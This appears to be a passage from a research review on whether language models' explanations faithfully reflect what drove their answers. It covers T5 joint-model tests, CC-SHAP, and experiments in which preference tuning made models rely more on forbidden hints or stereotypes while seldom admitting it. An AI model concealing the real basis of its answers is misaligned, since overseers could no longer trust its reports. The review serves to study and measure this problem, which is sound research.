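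Results are less encouraging for unusual behavior on open-ended prompts. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to find surprising responses and edit the prompts to discover what caused them. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a story. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it picked *Phineas and Ferb* because the show was a big hit. It chose the show in all 30 responses when the show was listed first, but in only 4 of 30 when the show was listed last.

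When asked afterwards to explain this kind of behavior, two Qwen models gave explanations that did not help any of five simulators predict the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues then trained the models to imitate the agent's explanations, which cited the experiments behind them. The new explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate than with no explanation. The models had learned to write confident, specific accounts of what would change their behavior, but these were often wrong.

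## Joint T5 models: do verdict and rationale depend on the same input?

Testing with a simulator doesn't show what the model itself used when it wrote a rationale. A more direct approach is to compare which parts of the input the verdict and the rationale each depend on when one model produces both. Wiegreffe and colleagues designed two tests that do this and applied them to joint models built from T5. They had trained these models only to imitate correct labels and human rationales, so the results give a baseline for how closely the two outputs are connected before any preference tuning.

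### Two tasks, one set of weights

For each case, the joint model writes a label, then the word "explanation", then a rationale. Learning to write rationales changed its verdicts, sometimes for the worse. Its accuracy on e-SNLI was nearly the same as that of the same version of T5 trained only on labels (90.81% against 90.95%), but it was 4.3 points lower on version 1.0 of CoS-E and 6.1 points lower on version 1.11.

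The two tasks therefore interfered with each other, but the model may still have used different evidence for each. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large model has more than enough weights to learn each task separately, so its labels could depend on shortcuts such as the word "sleeping" while its rationales drew on both sentences. WT5's developers had already warned that their own model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

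### Rationales written without labels

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the joint model with a pipeline of two T5 models. The first learned to write rationales from the cases and was never given a label. The second, here called the reader, learned to choose the correct label from human rationales. On CoS-E, it also received the answer options, but not the question. The table shows how often the reader chose correctly with rationales from three sources.

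| Source of the rationales | e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 | CoS-E 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Joint model | 90.52% | 62.00% | 53.15% |
| Writer trained without labels | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |

The joint model's rationales pointed to the correct label more often. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute this to the writer implicitly choosing the wrong answer more often when it isn't trained on labels. The gap is small on e-SNLI, probably because its 549,000 training examples share three labels, so the writer can learn what a rationale for each label looks like. CoS-E 1.0 has only 7,610 training questions, with 6,387 different answer options between them.

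Many rationales from such a writer would also contradict the verdicts of a separate classifier. On CoS-E 1.0, T5 trained only on labels answers 69.16% of questions correctly, while the reader answers 53.47% correctly using the label-free rationales. So on at least 15% of questions, the classifier is right and the reader uses the rationale to choose a different answer. Some of these mismatches are the reader's errors, since it makes mistakes even with human rationales.

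This comparison does not isolate the effect of label training. The joint model writes its label first and can fit the rationale to it, which the pipeline's writer cannot do. The pipeline's accuracy is also lower because its reader is not given the question. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave a deciding model the question as well as the human rationale, accuracy rose by 5.6 points on CoS-E 1.0 and 12.2 points on version 1.11. Like other measures of rationale–label consistency, these figures do not measure faithfulness.

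### Robustness equivalence

The first test gradually adds noise to the input and checks whether the verdict and the rationale fail at the same noise level. If noise flipped a moderation model's verdict from "remove" to "keep" while the rationale still described a threat, the two outputs could hardly be closely connected.

T5 represents each input token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Wiegreffe and colleagues added random noise to every embedding, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and raised its variance in steps of five. At each step they counted how many labels had changed. They also measured the quality of the rationales with the formula

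rationale quality = accuracy with the case and the rationale − accuracy with the case alone.

This resembles simulatability, except that the predicting model has to find the correct label instead of the joint model's verdict. Under heavy noise, the verdicts are often too garbled to predict.

For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the joint model kept answering "have fun" up to a variance of 15. The wording of its rationales changed, but each one still fitted the answer. At 20 it produced no valid label, and its rationale was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across CoS-E 1.0, answers and rationales also deteriorated at similar variances, with accuracy falling most steeply between 15 and 20 and rationale quality lowest at 20. Wiegreffe and colleagues drew the same conclusion for the other two datasets.

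This evidence is weaker than it seems. At high noise levels, the model largely stopped producing usable text. Accuracy fell to zero, well below random guessing, because the model no longer wrote the word that separates the label from the rationale. Two unrelated skills in the same T5, such as translation and sentiment classification, would probably fail together too. The quality score can also fall simply because the labels got worse, since Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a rationale that faithfully supports a wrong label gets a low score.

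### Feature importance agreement

The second test checks whether the words that matter to one output also matter to the other. It uses *gradients*, which measure how strongly an output would respond to a tiny change in an input token's embedding. For input token i, with embedding xᵢ, the two importance scores are

importance for the label = Σ ‖∂ℓₖ / ∂xᵢ‖₁, summed over the tokens k of the label

importance for the rationale = the same sum over the tokens of the rationale.

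Here ℓₖ is the model's raw score for the output token it chose at position k, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The test then has four steps:

1. Rank the input tokens of every example by one of the two scores.
2. Mask the top 10%, 20% or 30% of them, in both the training and the test examples.
3. Train a new joint model on the masked examples and measure its label accuracy and rationale quality.
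4. Repeat with randomly chosen tokens masked, and compare the damage.

Retraining avoids the unfamiliar-text problem of ordinary deletion tests. The random baseline is necessary because masking any words does some harm.

Wiegreffe and colleagues first confirmed that each output's scores worked for that output. Masking the words that mattered to the label lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, and masking the words that mattered to the rationale damaged the rationales more than random masking did. They then tested each set of words on the other output. Masking the words that mattered to the rationale also lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, and masking the words that mattered to the label damaged the rationales. Both of these results held on all three datasets, although the test required only one of them.

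Doing better than random is a weak test, because two models with no weights in common could pass it on cases like the race-track example, where any competent classifier and any sensible rationale would need the words "track" and "yard". Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the damage shows how useful the masked words are to a new model, which may not use them as the original did. Masking the words that mattered to the rationale hurt label accuracy less than masking the words that mattered to the label, so the two sets of words overlapped only partly. A study of decoupling would need to measure that gap, because a pass-or-fail result does not record its size.

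Parcalabescu and Frank were surprised that the T5 models passed both tests, and suggest that loose thresholds and untested design choices may be responsible. However, *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) gives the result some support, reporting that a model with a different design, which also draws on snippets of commonsense knowledge, passed both tests.

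### Failures that the two tests miss

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the properties they tested as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* later applied its word-insertion test to the same size of T5 and found failures that the earlier tests can miss. In one e-SNLI pair, changing "A tall person in a suit" to "A tall person in a blue suit" changed the verdict from neutral to contradiction, but the rationale, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the color.

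The test found at least one such failure for 31% to 37% of e-SNLI test items and 49% to 59% of CoS-E items, depending on the design. Because the test tried many insertions per item, these figures don't estimate how many ordinary rationales are unfaithful. But the failures show that even when a model's label and rationale draw on similar words on average, a particular word can change the label without being reflected in the rationale.

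The same experiments compared joint models with two-stage systems like those Hase and colleagues built, which bears on whether sharing weights keeps verdicts and rationales linked. The joint models failed the insertion test less often in all six matched comparisons, though sometimes by less than a point.

Another test in the same paper builds a new input from the rationale and checks whether the verdict stays the same. For example, a model justified "neutral" by writing that people talking "does not mean they are having a chat". Given "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new pair, it chose "entailment". On ComVE, where the task is to spot which of two sentences defies common sense, the joint models failed this test more often (on 37% and 40% of items) than the two-stage systems (23% and 29%), so sharing weights did not reliably keep verdicts and rationales consistent.

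### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank applied the idea behind feature importance agreement to larger language models with a measure called CC-SHAP. It compares how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, without retraining the model.

The contributions are *Shapley values*, a concept from game theory. To find a token's value, the method hides different subsets of the other tokens and averages how much adding the token back changes the output's probability. In the earlier post, the threat and the slur can be treated as the only two units. The probability of "remove" is 0.90 with both, 0.88 with only the threat, 0.85 with only the slur and 0.15 with neither. Adding the threat raises the probability by 0.73 if the slur is absent and by 0.05 if it is present, so the threat's Shapley value is the average, 0.39. The slur's is 0.36. These values show that both contributed,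 even though deleting either one alone barely changed the probability.

To get from these values to a score, the method

1. divides each token's value by the sum of the absolute values, so that answers and explanations are on the same scale;
2. averages these shares over all the tokens of the output, since an explanation is many tokens long;
3. calculates the cosine similarity between the answer's list of shares and the explanation's.

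The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher means more similar. It could distinguish the two moderation models that both cite the threat. Suppose the threat contributes 95% to the rationale and the slur 5%. The score is 1 if the verdict has the same shares, as it might in model B, and about 0.10 if the verdict's shares are reversed, as in model A.

But CC-SHAP measures only what prompted the explanation, not whether the explanation is true. A slur might lead model A both to remove the post and to write a sentence about threats, because slurs and threats often occurred together in its training data. The slur would then dominate both lists, and the false rationale would score close to 1.

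Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table gives the scores for explanations written after the answer, for each base model and its chat-tuned version.

| Model | e-SNLI, base | e-SNLI, chat | Five-task average, base | Five-task average, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | −0.11 | 0.13 | −0.09 | 0.06 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | −0.08 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
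| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The chat versions scored higher in 22 of the 25 comparisons behind these averages, and all three exceptions involved Falcon 40B. The pattern was less consistent for explanations written before the answer, especially for the Falcon models. Model size made no clear difference.

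These results give no evidence that chat tuning, which can include preference tuning, weakens the link between answers and explanations. As with Olmo 3, though, the tuning covered whole responses, so the results are only loosely relevant to training rationales separately. The models also did poorly on the tasks. On e-SNLI, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, nine of the 11 scored 41% or lower, so there was often little reasoning to report. Siegel and colleagues, who found base models ahead on e-SNLI, gave every model ten worked examples in the prompt.

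The choice of similarity measure matters too. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) made similar comparisons for about 428,000 explanations by two Llama models, using faster estimates of each token's importance. They sampled five explanations per question. With one model on commonsense questions, the average cosine score (multiplied by 100) was 7.7 for the worst of the five and 8.7 for the best. Spearman correlation, which compares only how the tokens rank by importance, ranged from 5 to 32 (also multiplied by 100).

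One claimed advantage of CC-SHAP is its stability. *From Plausible to Actionable* objects that faithfulness tests are unstable because language models can give different answers and explanations each time they receive the same input. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their tests three times, CC-SHAP's results varied much less than those of the other tests. Part of that stability may come from cosine similarity, which barely separates good explanations from bad ones.

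The results also depend on how researchers estimate importance. Admoni and colleagues ranked the same sets of five explanations with LIME and with a gradient-based method. The two methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, which is what chance would give.

### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP, like earlier tests, measures *self-consistency* rather than faithfulness. Their objection to the earlier tests, that separate parts of a model can produce consistent outputs, also applies to CC-SHAP. They compare all these tests to a police interrogation, in which a suspect may keep a false story straight for hours. A pass is always provisional, because the next question might expose an inconsistency. They think that measuring faithfulness requires evidence from inside the model, similar to the blood pressure and sweat readings a lie detector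 uses.

They support this by running eight earlier tests and CC-SHAP on the same models and data. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on e-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of explanations passed, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored either 0% or 100% on most tests because it did not respond to the changes in its input. This disagreement shows that the tests do not all measure the same property, though some were designed for different kinds of explanation.

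Despite the objection, failures such as the "blue" example are still evidence of unfaithfulness. Decoupling is also a claim about how verdicts and rationales depend on the input, and researchers can test much of that without looking inside the model.

Parcalabescu and Frank note that there is no ground truth for faithfulness to check the tests against. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to create one by altering facts stored in models. A model altered to treat Berlin as the capital of France should say no when asked whether the capital is Paris, and so should a model altered to treat London as the capital. The two models give the same answer for different reasons. For the Berlin model, a good measure should score the explanation about Berlin higher than the one about London.

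Random scoring would get 50% of such pairs right. For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP got between 47% and 56% right on three of the four tasks, depending on the model. Results on the fourth task were erratic (35% and 90%), probably because the alterations often failed. CC-SHAP beat simulatability and word insertion, which were right less than 8% of the time. But the comparison favors CC-SHAP, because the other two measures give coarse scores that often tie, and Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures.

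*NeuroFaith* (2025) looks inside the model, as Parcalabescu and Frank recommended. It compares what an explanation says with an analysis of the model's internal representations, on classification and two-step reasoning questions. It covers only explanations written after the answer, and its results depend on whether the researchers examined the right part of the model.

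## Preference tuning when the prompt contains a forbidden hint

The T5 models had learned only by imitation. Ferreira and colleagues tested what happens when a reward model steers a language model's responses. They put a hint in the prompt, told the model not to use it, and measured how much the model relied on the hint and how often its reasoning acknowledged it, both before and after tuning. This comparison is the most direct evidence so far on decoupling, although the tuning did not treat rationales separately from verdicts.

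### Two tasks with a hint to ignore

In *Math Book*, the model solves multiple-choice algebra problems. Each prompt includes a "math book" of three problems with worked solutions to two of them, one of which is the problem the model has to solve. It also contains the instruction "Do not use the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." One problem is to work out how long a patient needs to take five tablets at 15-minute intervals. The answer is 60 minutes, because the patient takes the first tablet immediately.

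In *BiasQA*, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. For example, a dental assistant tells a patient that "she" or "he" will start the procedure soon. Nothing in the sentence indicates the assistant's gender, so there is no correct answer. The profession is the hint, and the prompt tells the model not to rely on stereotypes about professions. The researchers count how often the model picks the stereotypical pronoun.

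To measure reliance, they replace the relevant solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Reliance is the resulting drop in accuracy or in stereotypical choices. They call a single explanation unfaithful if

1. the model gives the correct answer, or the stereotypical pronoun, when the hint is in the prompt;
2. it does not do so when the hint is missing;
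3. its response does not acknowledge using the hint.

When the prompt lacked the relevant solution to the tablet problem, the starting model multiplied five by 15 and answered 75 minutes. With the solution in the prompt, it answered 60 minutes and presented the solution's list of times as its own reasoning.

Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each response acknowledged the hint. Its judgments matched the researchers' labels on 95% of sampled Math Book responses but only 79% of sampled BiasQA responses. On BiasQA it tended to report acknowledgments that were not there, so the BiasQA acknowledgment rates are probably too high.

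### Before tuning

The main experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. When it always chose the most probable next token, it solved 56.7% of the Math Book problems without the relevant solution and 74.8% with it, a gain of 18.1 points. The acknowledgment rate rose only from zero to 1.6%, so the model was already using the forbidden solutions but almost never acknowledging it.

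By the three-part definition, 24.8% of its explanations were unfaithful. This is higher than the 18.1% accuracy gain because that gain is a net figure. On about 7% or 8% of problems, the model was right only when the relevant solution was missing. Changing a prompt can evidently change an answer for reasons unrelated to copying, so the 24.8% probably includes some chance changes.

BiasQA started out differently, with reasoning that often mentioned stereotypes. Naming the profession raised stereotypical choices by 4.8 points and acknowledgments of stereotypes by 12.1 points, but 13.7% of explanations were still unfaithful.

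The model had already been trained on human preferences "before tuning", because the researchers started from Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1. That earlier training might partly explain why the model almost never admitted using the hint in Math Book. Admissions were already so rare that they had little room to fall further.

### Choosing the best of 16 responses

Ferreira and colleagues used two publicly available reward models from the Skywork series, a 27-billion-parameter model built on Gemma 2 and an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. They first used them for best-of-N selection. The table gives the results for the Gemma reward model.

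| | One sampled response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: accuracy with the solution | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: accuracy without it | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Math Book: acknowledgment rate with the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA: stereotypical choices with the profession | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: stereotypical choices without it | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA: acknowledgment rate with the profession | 23.3% | 30.3% |

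The Math Book results are not strong evidence of decoupling. With the solution in the prompt, accuracy rose by 18.4 points while acknowledgment fell by one point. But accuracy rose by 22.2 points without the solution, because the reward model is good at identifying correct answers. The gain from having the solution therefore shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0, though it had less room to grow as accuracy approached 100%. The fall in acknowledgment is also about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

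The smaller Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, fits the prediction better. With selection, it gained 17.5 points from the solution, up from 11.8, while acknowledgment went from 3.0% to 2.2%.

BiasQA gives clearer evidence for the 8-billion-parameter model. Selection hardly changed the share of stereotypical choices without the profession, but raised it by almost 16 points with it. Reliance on the profession rose from 7.6 to 20.9 points, but acknowledgment rose by only 7 points. The Gemma reward model apparently gave higher scores to responses with the stereotypical pronoun, even though the prompt asked for an unbiased answer.

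The paper also reports that the share of unfaithful explanations grew steadily as the number of candidates increased. For Math Book, part of that growth comes from comparing the *selected* response to the prompt with the hint against a *random* response to the prompt without it. Selected answers are more often correct even when there is no hint, so the share would rise even if the hint had no effect. This matters much less for BiasQA, where selection barely changed the choices made without the hint.

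### Tuning the model with DPO

Next, Ferreira and colleagues trained the model itself with DPO. The model wrote ten responses to each training question, the reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair. The researchers used 3,000 questions for Math Book and 2,541 for BiasQA, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

The table gives the share of unfaithful explanations on the test questions. "Single" means the model always chose the most probable next token. "Majority" means the model wrote 16 responses and the researchers took the most common verdict. The margins are standard deviations across the three seeds.

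| | Before DPO | DPO with the Gemma reward model | DPO with the Llama reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, single | 24.8% | 27.2% ± 1.0 | 25.7% ± 0.5 |
| Math Book, majority | 27.2% ± 1.5 | 33.9% ± 0.9 | 34.0% ± 0.7 |
| BiasQA, single | 13.7% | 20.8% ± 1.2 | 13.2% ± 0.8 |
| BiasQA, majority | 14.1% ± 1.5 | 25.0% ± 1.7 | 9.8% ± 1.3 |

These margins understate the uncertainty because they cover variation between runs but not the choice of test questions. With 254 questions for Math Book and 315 for BiasQA, each percentage has a sampling error of roughly four or five points either way. The before-and-after comparisons are somewhat more precise because they use the same questions, but the changes of one to two points in the first row could easily be noise. The rise from 14.1% to 25.0% in BiasQA is too large to dismiss as noise.

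The change was mostly in the verdicts. Under majority voting with the Gemma reward model, the profession's effect on stereotypical choices doubled, from 10.5 to 20.9 points. Acknowledgment also rose, from 2.6% to 7.2%, but not enough to match the increase in bias. The model became more biased rather than starting to hide a bias it used to admit.

With the Llama reward model, acknowledgment fell from 2.6% to 0.6%, so the fall to 9.8% does not indicate greater candor either. Reliance also fell slightly, from 10.5 to 8.0 points, but only because the tuned model chose the stereotypical pronoun more often even when the profession was missing (57.2%, up from 47.4%). It may have responded to other words in the sentence or defaulted to a pronoun that often matched the stereotype. The definition of unfaithfulness misses such cases because it counts only verdicts that change when the profession is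 removed.

The pattern was similar on Math Book. With single responses and the Gemma reward model, the gain from relying on the forbidden solution grew from 18.1 to 23.9 points, and the share of responses acknowledging it rose from 1.6% to 4.3%. Across the two tasks, two reward models and two ways of choosing a response, DPO increased reliance in seven of eight comparisons, and in each of those seven, acknowledgment either rose by less than reliance or fell.

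Another weakness of the majority figures is that they seem to inflate the share of unfaithful explanations, both before and after DPO. A question apparently counted as acknowledged only if most of the 16 responses acknowledged the stereotype, so a model that did so in six of them would have counted as concealing it. Before DPO, almost a quarter of individual BiasQA responses acknowledged a stereotype, but the rate under majority voting was only 2.6%. The single-response results avoid this problem, and with the Gemma reward model they also show a clear rise in unfaithful explanations on BiasQA.

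In the dental assistant example, the model chose "she" before DPO partly because it associated explaining things with female speakers in many cultures. After DPO with an ordinary reward model, it still chose "she" but cited a supposed trend towards "she" as the default pronoun in professional English. When the sentence said "person" instead of "dental assistant", the original model picked "he", which it called the more traditional default.

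The smaller Llama model gave similar results. In Math Book, the share of unfaithful explanations under majority voting rose from 21.1% to 39.9% with both reward models. In BiasQA, it rose from 17.2% to 19.5% with the Gemma reward model, a change within the variation between seeds, and fell to 12.4% with the Llama reward model. So the direction of the effect in BiasQA depended on the reward model for both sizes of language model.

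### Telling the reward model what the hint did

Ferreira and colleagues then tried giving the reward model information it normally lacks, namely whether the answer depended on the hint. During training, they also had the language model answer each question without the hint. If the comparison suggested that the hint had mattered, they added a sentence such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the response before the reward model scored it.

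They tried two rules for adding this disclaimer. Under the *any-change* rule, they added it whenever the answers with and without the hint differed. Under the *hint-match* rule, they added it only when the answer with the hint was correct or stereotypical and the answer without it was not. The hint-match rule is more precise, but for Math Book it requires knowing the correct answer.

The disclaimer was added whether or not the response already admitted using the hint, so leaving the hint out of the explanation no longer protected the score. A model can avoid the disclaimer only by giving an answer that does not depend on the hint, so the method does not reward candor itself.

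The repair needs no retraining of the reward model. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations after DPO, under majority voting.

| | Ordinary reward model | Any-change rule | Hint-match rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasQA, Gemma reward model | 25.0% ± 1.7 | 7.5% ± 2.2 | 11.7% ± 3.6 |
| BiasQA, Llama reward model | 9.8% ± 1.3 | 2.4% ± 0.6 | 3.9% ± 0.8 |
| Math Book, Gemma reward model | 33.9% ± 0.9 | 35.2% ± 2.4 | 32.5% ± 0.5 |
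| Math Book, Llama reward model | 34.0% ± 0.7 | 33.6% ± 1.2 | 31.6% ± 3.5 |

In BiasQA, the repair brought the share below its level before DPO. With the Gemma reward model and the any-change rule, the profession's effect on stereotypical choices fell from 20.9 to 7.5 points, so the model relied on the hint less, and acknowledgment of the hint rose from 7.2% to 19.0%. In Math Book, the differences were mostly within the variation between seeds, and every share stayed above the original 27.2%.

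The reward model's preference for correct answers may explain the contrast. In a separate test, it scored correct answers higher than wrong ones whether or not they included a disclaimer about using the solution. A copied answer with a disclaimer could therefore still score higher than an honest wrong answer. BiasQA has no correct answers, so a preference for correctness was less likely to outweigh the disclaimer there.

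The disclaimers were also unreliable because each one depended on a single sampled answer to the prompt without the hint. If the model copied the solution but also happened to solve the problem without it, the copied answer received no disclaimer. The any-change rule could also attach the disclaimer to wrong answers, which clearly weren't copied from the solution.

In best-of-16 selection, the hint-match rule worked better. With the Gemma reward model, it removed 71% of the extra stereotypical choices that came with the profession and 41% of the extra accuracy that came with the solution, compared with 32% and 9% for the any-change rule. Adding the disclaimer to *every* response did very little, so the benefit came from marking for the reward model which responses had depended on the hint, not from the wording alone.

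The researchers also tested the Math Book models on 300 multiple-choice questions about software that included the same kind of forbidden solution. The repaired models relied on the solution less than the ordinary DPO models in five of eight comparisons, and the two groups differed little in how often they acknowledged it. This is weak evidence that the repair carries over to other tasks.

The bigger practical limit is that someone must know which cue to remove and be able to remove it on its own. Replacing "dental assistant" with "person" is easy, but a moderation team may not suspect that its model reacts to a particular dialect or turn of phrase, and rewriting a post to remove it could change much else about the post.

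### How closely this matches separate training

The reward model scored the verdict and the reasoning together. The preferred and rejected responses in a DPO pair could contain different verdicts, so training could directly favor one verdict over another, and the verdicts did change. A developer who tunes only rationales would compare two explanations of the *same* verdict. The increased reliance that accounts for most of the rise in BiasQA might then be smaller or absent, although tuning the rationales could still shift the verdicts because the same weights produce both.

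The reasoning also came before the verdict, so a dubious argument about default pronouns may have helped lead the model to choose "she".

The instruction not to use the hint matters most. A response that admits using a forbidden solution also admits disobeying, so it is reasonable for a reward model to score it lower. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with 200 Math Book problems. They had Llama 3.3 70B write a wrong answer, a correct answer that admitted using the solution, and a correct answer that did not. The Gemma reward model gave the answer with the admission a lower score when the prompt contained the ban, but gave both correct answers high scores when they removed it.

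In Math Book, the incentive to hide the hint therefore came largely from the ban. This limits how far the result applies to ordinary rationales, though Chua and Evans found that their GPT-4o grader favored responses that did not mention some cues, even when no instruction had prohibited those cues. Bans also occur in practice. A moderation policy might forbid removing posts because of the author's religion, and lenders are not allowed to use protected characteristics. An honest rationale would be most valuable in such cases, but a grader would probably give it a low score.

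The experiments therefore support the claim that a reward that cannot detect the use of a hint can make a model rely on the hint more without a matching increase in how often it admits doing so. This claim is narrower than the paper's discussion of "fabricated" explanations might suggest. The experiments do not show that scoring rationales separately has this effect, and the BiasQA results show that even joint scoring can move the measured rate in either direction.

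### The same model family at successive stages

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) used public checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 reasoning model to follow its explanations through the full training process. They tested the model after pretraining, after imitation of good responses, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They placed a wrong answer in a block of metadata around each question, and the prompt did not forbid using it.

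The experiment used 100 difficult questions that every checkpoint could usually answer correctly without the hint, with 20 responses sampled for each. The *follow rate* is how often the model chose the planted answer. The *concealment rate* is the share of those responses whose reasoning did not openly rely on the hint, corrected for how often the model would have chosen the planted answer without it.

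| Stage | Follow rate | Concealment rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19% | 43% |
| After DPO | 15% | 57% |
| After reinforcement learning | 10% | 51% |

The results for the pretrained model are hard to interpret because it often gave an answer with no reasoning. The model followed the hint less often after DPO than after imitation, but when it did follow the hint, it concealed it more often. The small drop in concealment after reinforcement learning was not statistically significant.

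Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all responses that followed the hint silently. After imitation, about 8% of responses did so, and 11% followed it openly. After DPO, the figures were about 9% and 6%, so DPO mainly reduced open reliance and left silent reliance nearly unchanged. By the final stage, silent reliance had dropped to about 5%. These estimates are rough because of the correction for chance, but they suggest that a higher concealment rate need not mean more concealed answers overall.

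The transcripts do show a change in style. After imitation, the model often worked out the correct answer, noticed that it conflicted with the metadata, and chose the metadata's answer anyway, writing in one case "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After DPO, it was more likely to reinterpret the question until the hinted answer seemed right. Reasoning before answering made the model follow the hint 11 to 13 percentage points less often at the other two post-training stages, but made almost no difference after DPO.

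The term "concealed" is loose, because 57% of the responses counted as concealing the hint after DPO, and 76% after reinforcement learning, still named the metadata in some way. Many of the later responses used a field that gave the question's success rate rather than the planted answer. Dhoot and colleagues caution that their results cover one model family and one dataset.

By contrast, the normalized gain that Mayne and colleagues measured rose during the same family's post-training and peaked at 34.3% after the last round of reinforcement learning.

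The two findings are compatible. Most of Mayne and colleagues' cases come from subjects such as medicine and income, where the features that drive a verdict are usually acceptable reasons to give for it. A model's explanations can become more accurate about its use of chest pain as evidence while becoming less likely to disclose that it copied an answer, so a developer needs both tests to detect both changes.

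Mayne and colleagues also looked for signs that models hide reasons people disapprove of, which might happen if preference tuning rewards respectable explanations. For each feature, they compared how often a rationale misled all five of their predictors when the feature differed between the two cases and when it didn't. Misleading rationales were no more common when race, sex or age changed in income predictions, but they were 83% more common when radiation therapy changed in predictions of breast cancer recurrence. The models seemed to have more trouble explaining features that call for expertise than sensitive ones. The comparison covers only finished models, so it cannot show the effect of any training stage. Individual cases can also depart from the general pattern. In one income case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not mention race or marital status, even though its prediction changed when those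 features did.

### Null results and results that depend on the reward

The word-insertion tests by Siegel and colleagues included 34 pretrained models and their instruction-trained versions. The instruction-trained models could write longer or shorter rationales on request. Longer rationales mentioned more of the inserted words that had changed a verdict, but also more of the words that had not. Instruction training made this trade-off adjustable but did not clearly improve it overall.

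This is close to a null result. But plausible and faithful rationales are probably the same on ordinary tasks like these, so the tasks were unlikely to reveal the problem that Ferreira and colleagues studied. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model could learn to explain itself faithfully except where people would disapprove of its real reasons, and that tests on natural tasks would then overestimate its faithfulness.

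Training a model only to give better verdicts also seems to do little to make its explanations more faithful. Doi and colleagues trained models on correct labels, then tested whether the words the models named as important affected their verdicts. The faithfulness scores often improved by less than 0.01 or got worse. Because this training included no rationales, it is a useful baseline for studies that do train them.

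Other experiments suggest that the effect of DPO depends on what the preference pairs reward. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO raised most faithfulness scores when a faithfulness measure guided the training. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) edited a model's intermediate reasoning and scored whether its final answer changed to match. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, DPO raised this score from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem, a set of chemistry exam answers to grade. On AVeriTeC, a fact-checking task, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92, but the model's answers depended about as much on its written reasoning as before (the score was 0.31 before and 0.29 after).

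Some studies use "faithfulness" to mean accuracy about a source document rather than about the model's own reasons. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), for example, uses the word this way when it finds that DPO weakened a model's preference for faithful summaries of safety-related text.

A score labeled "faithfulness" can actually measure quality. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math. Its GRPO training, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same question, rewarded correct answers and proper formatting. For the largest model, GRPO scored higher than DPO on two faithfulness scores, by 0.491 to 0.314 and 0.748 to 0.576.

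The first score measures whether the model's reasoning entails a reference explanation, and the second is another model's rating of how coherent and correct the reasoning is. Both depend only on the text, so a model that copied its answer from a hidden solution and then wrote a tidy derivation would score well on both. Mohammadi and colleagues also did not report scores for the models before training, so we cannot tell from their results whether either method made the explanations more or less faithful.

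## Judge models rewarded for their justifications

In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, a reward model gave a single score to the reasoning and the answer together. Developers of *judge models*, which compare or grade other models' answers, have started to score the two separately. Developers often use a judge model's verdicts as rewards when they train the models it grades. Older reward models output only a number, so anyone who wants the reason for a score has to investigate from outside the model. A *generative reward model* reads a prompt and two answers, writes a critique as its rationale, and then picks the better answer.

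### Training on verdicts alone

As *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains, the usual training signal is whether the judge picked the answer that people preferred. For a group of judgments of the same two answers, GRPO turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose six of eight judgments pick the preferred answer. Each of the six gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0.58, and each of the other two gets an advantage of −1.73. Training reinforces all six equally, even if one is based on a check of the facts and another only on the answer's layout. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the group.

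*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a right verdict with poor reasons. A user asks for ads for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred the second of two answers, mainly because the first left out the name and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3 chose the second answer and gave both reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose it, but its reasons were that the answer *said* its ads were under 100 characters, used emoji and labeled each option. o3's reasons matched three of the experts' four points, and o3-mini's matched none.

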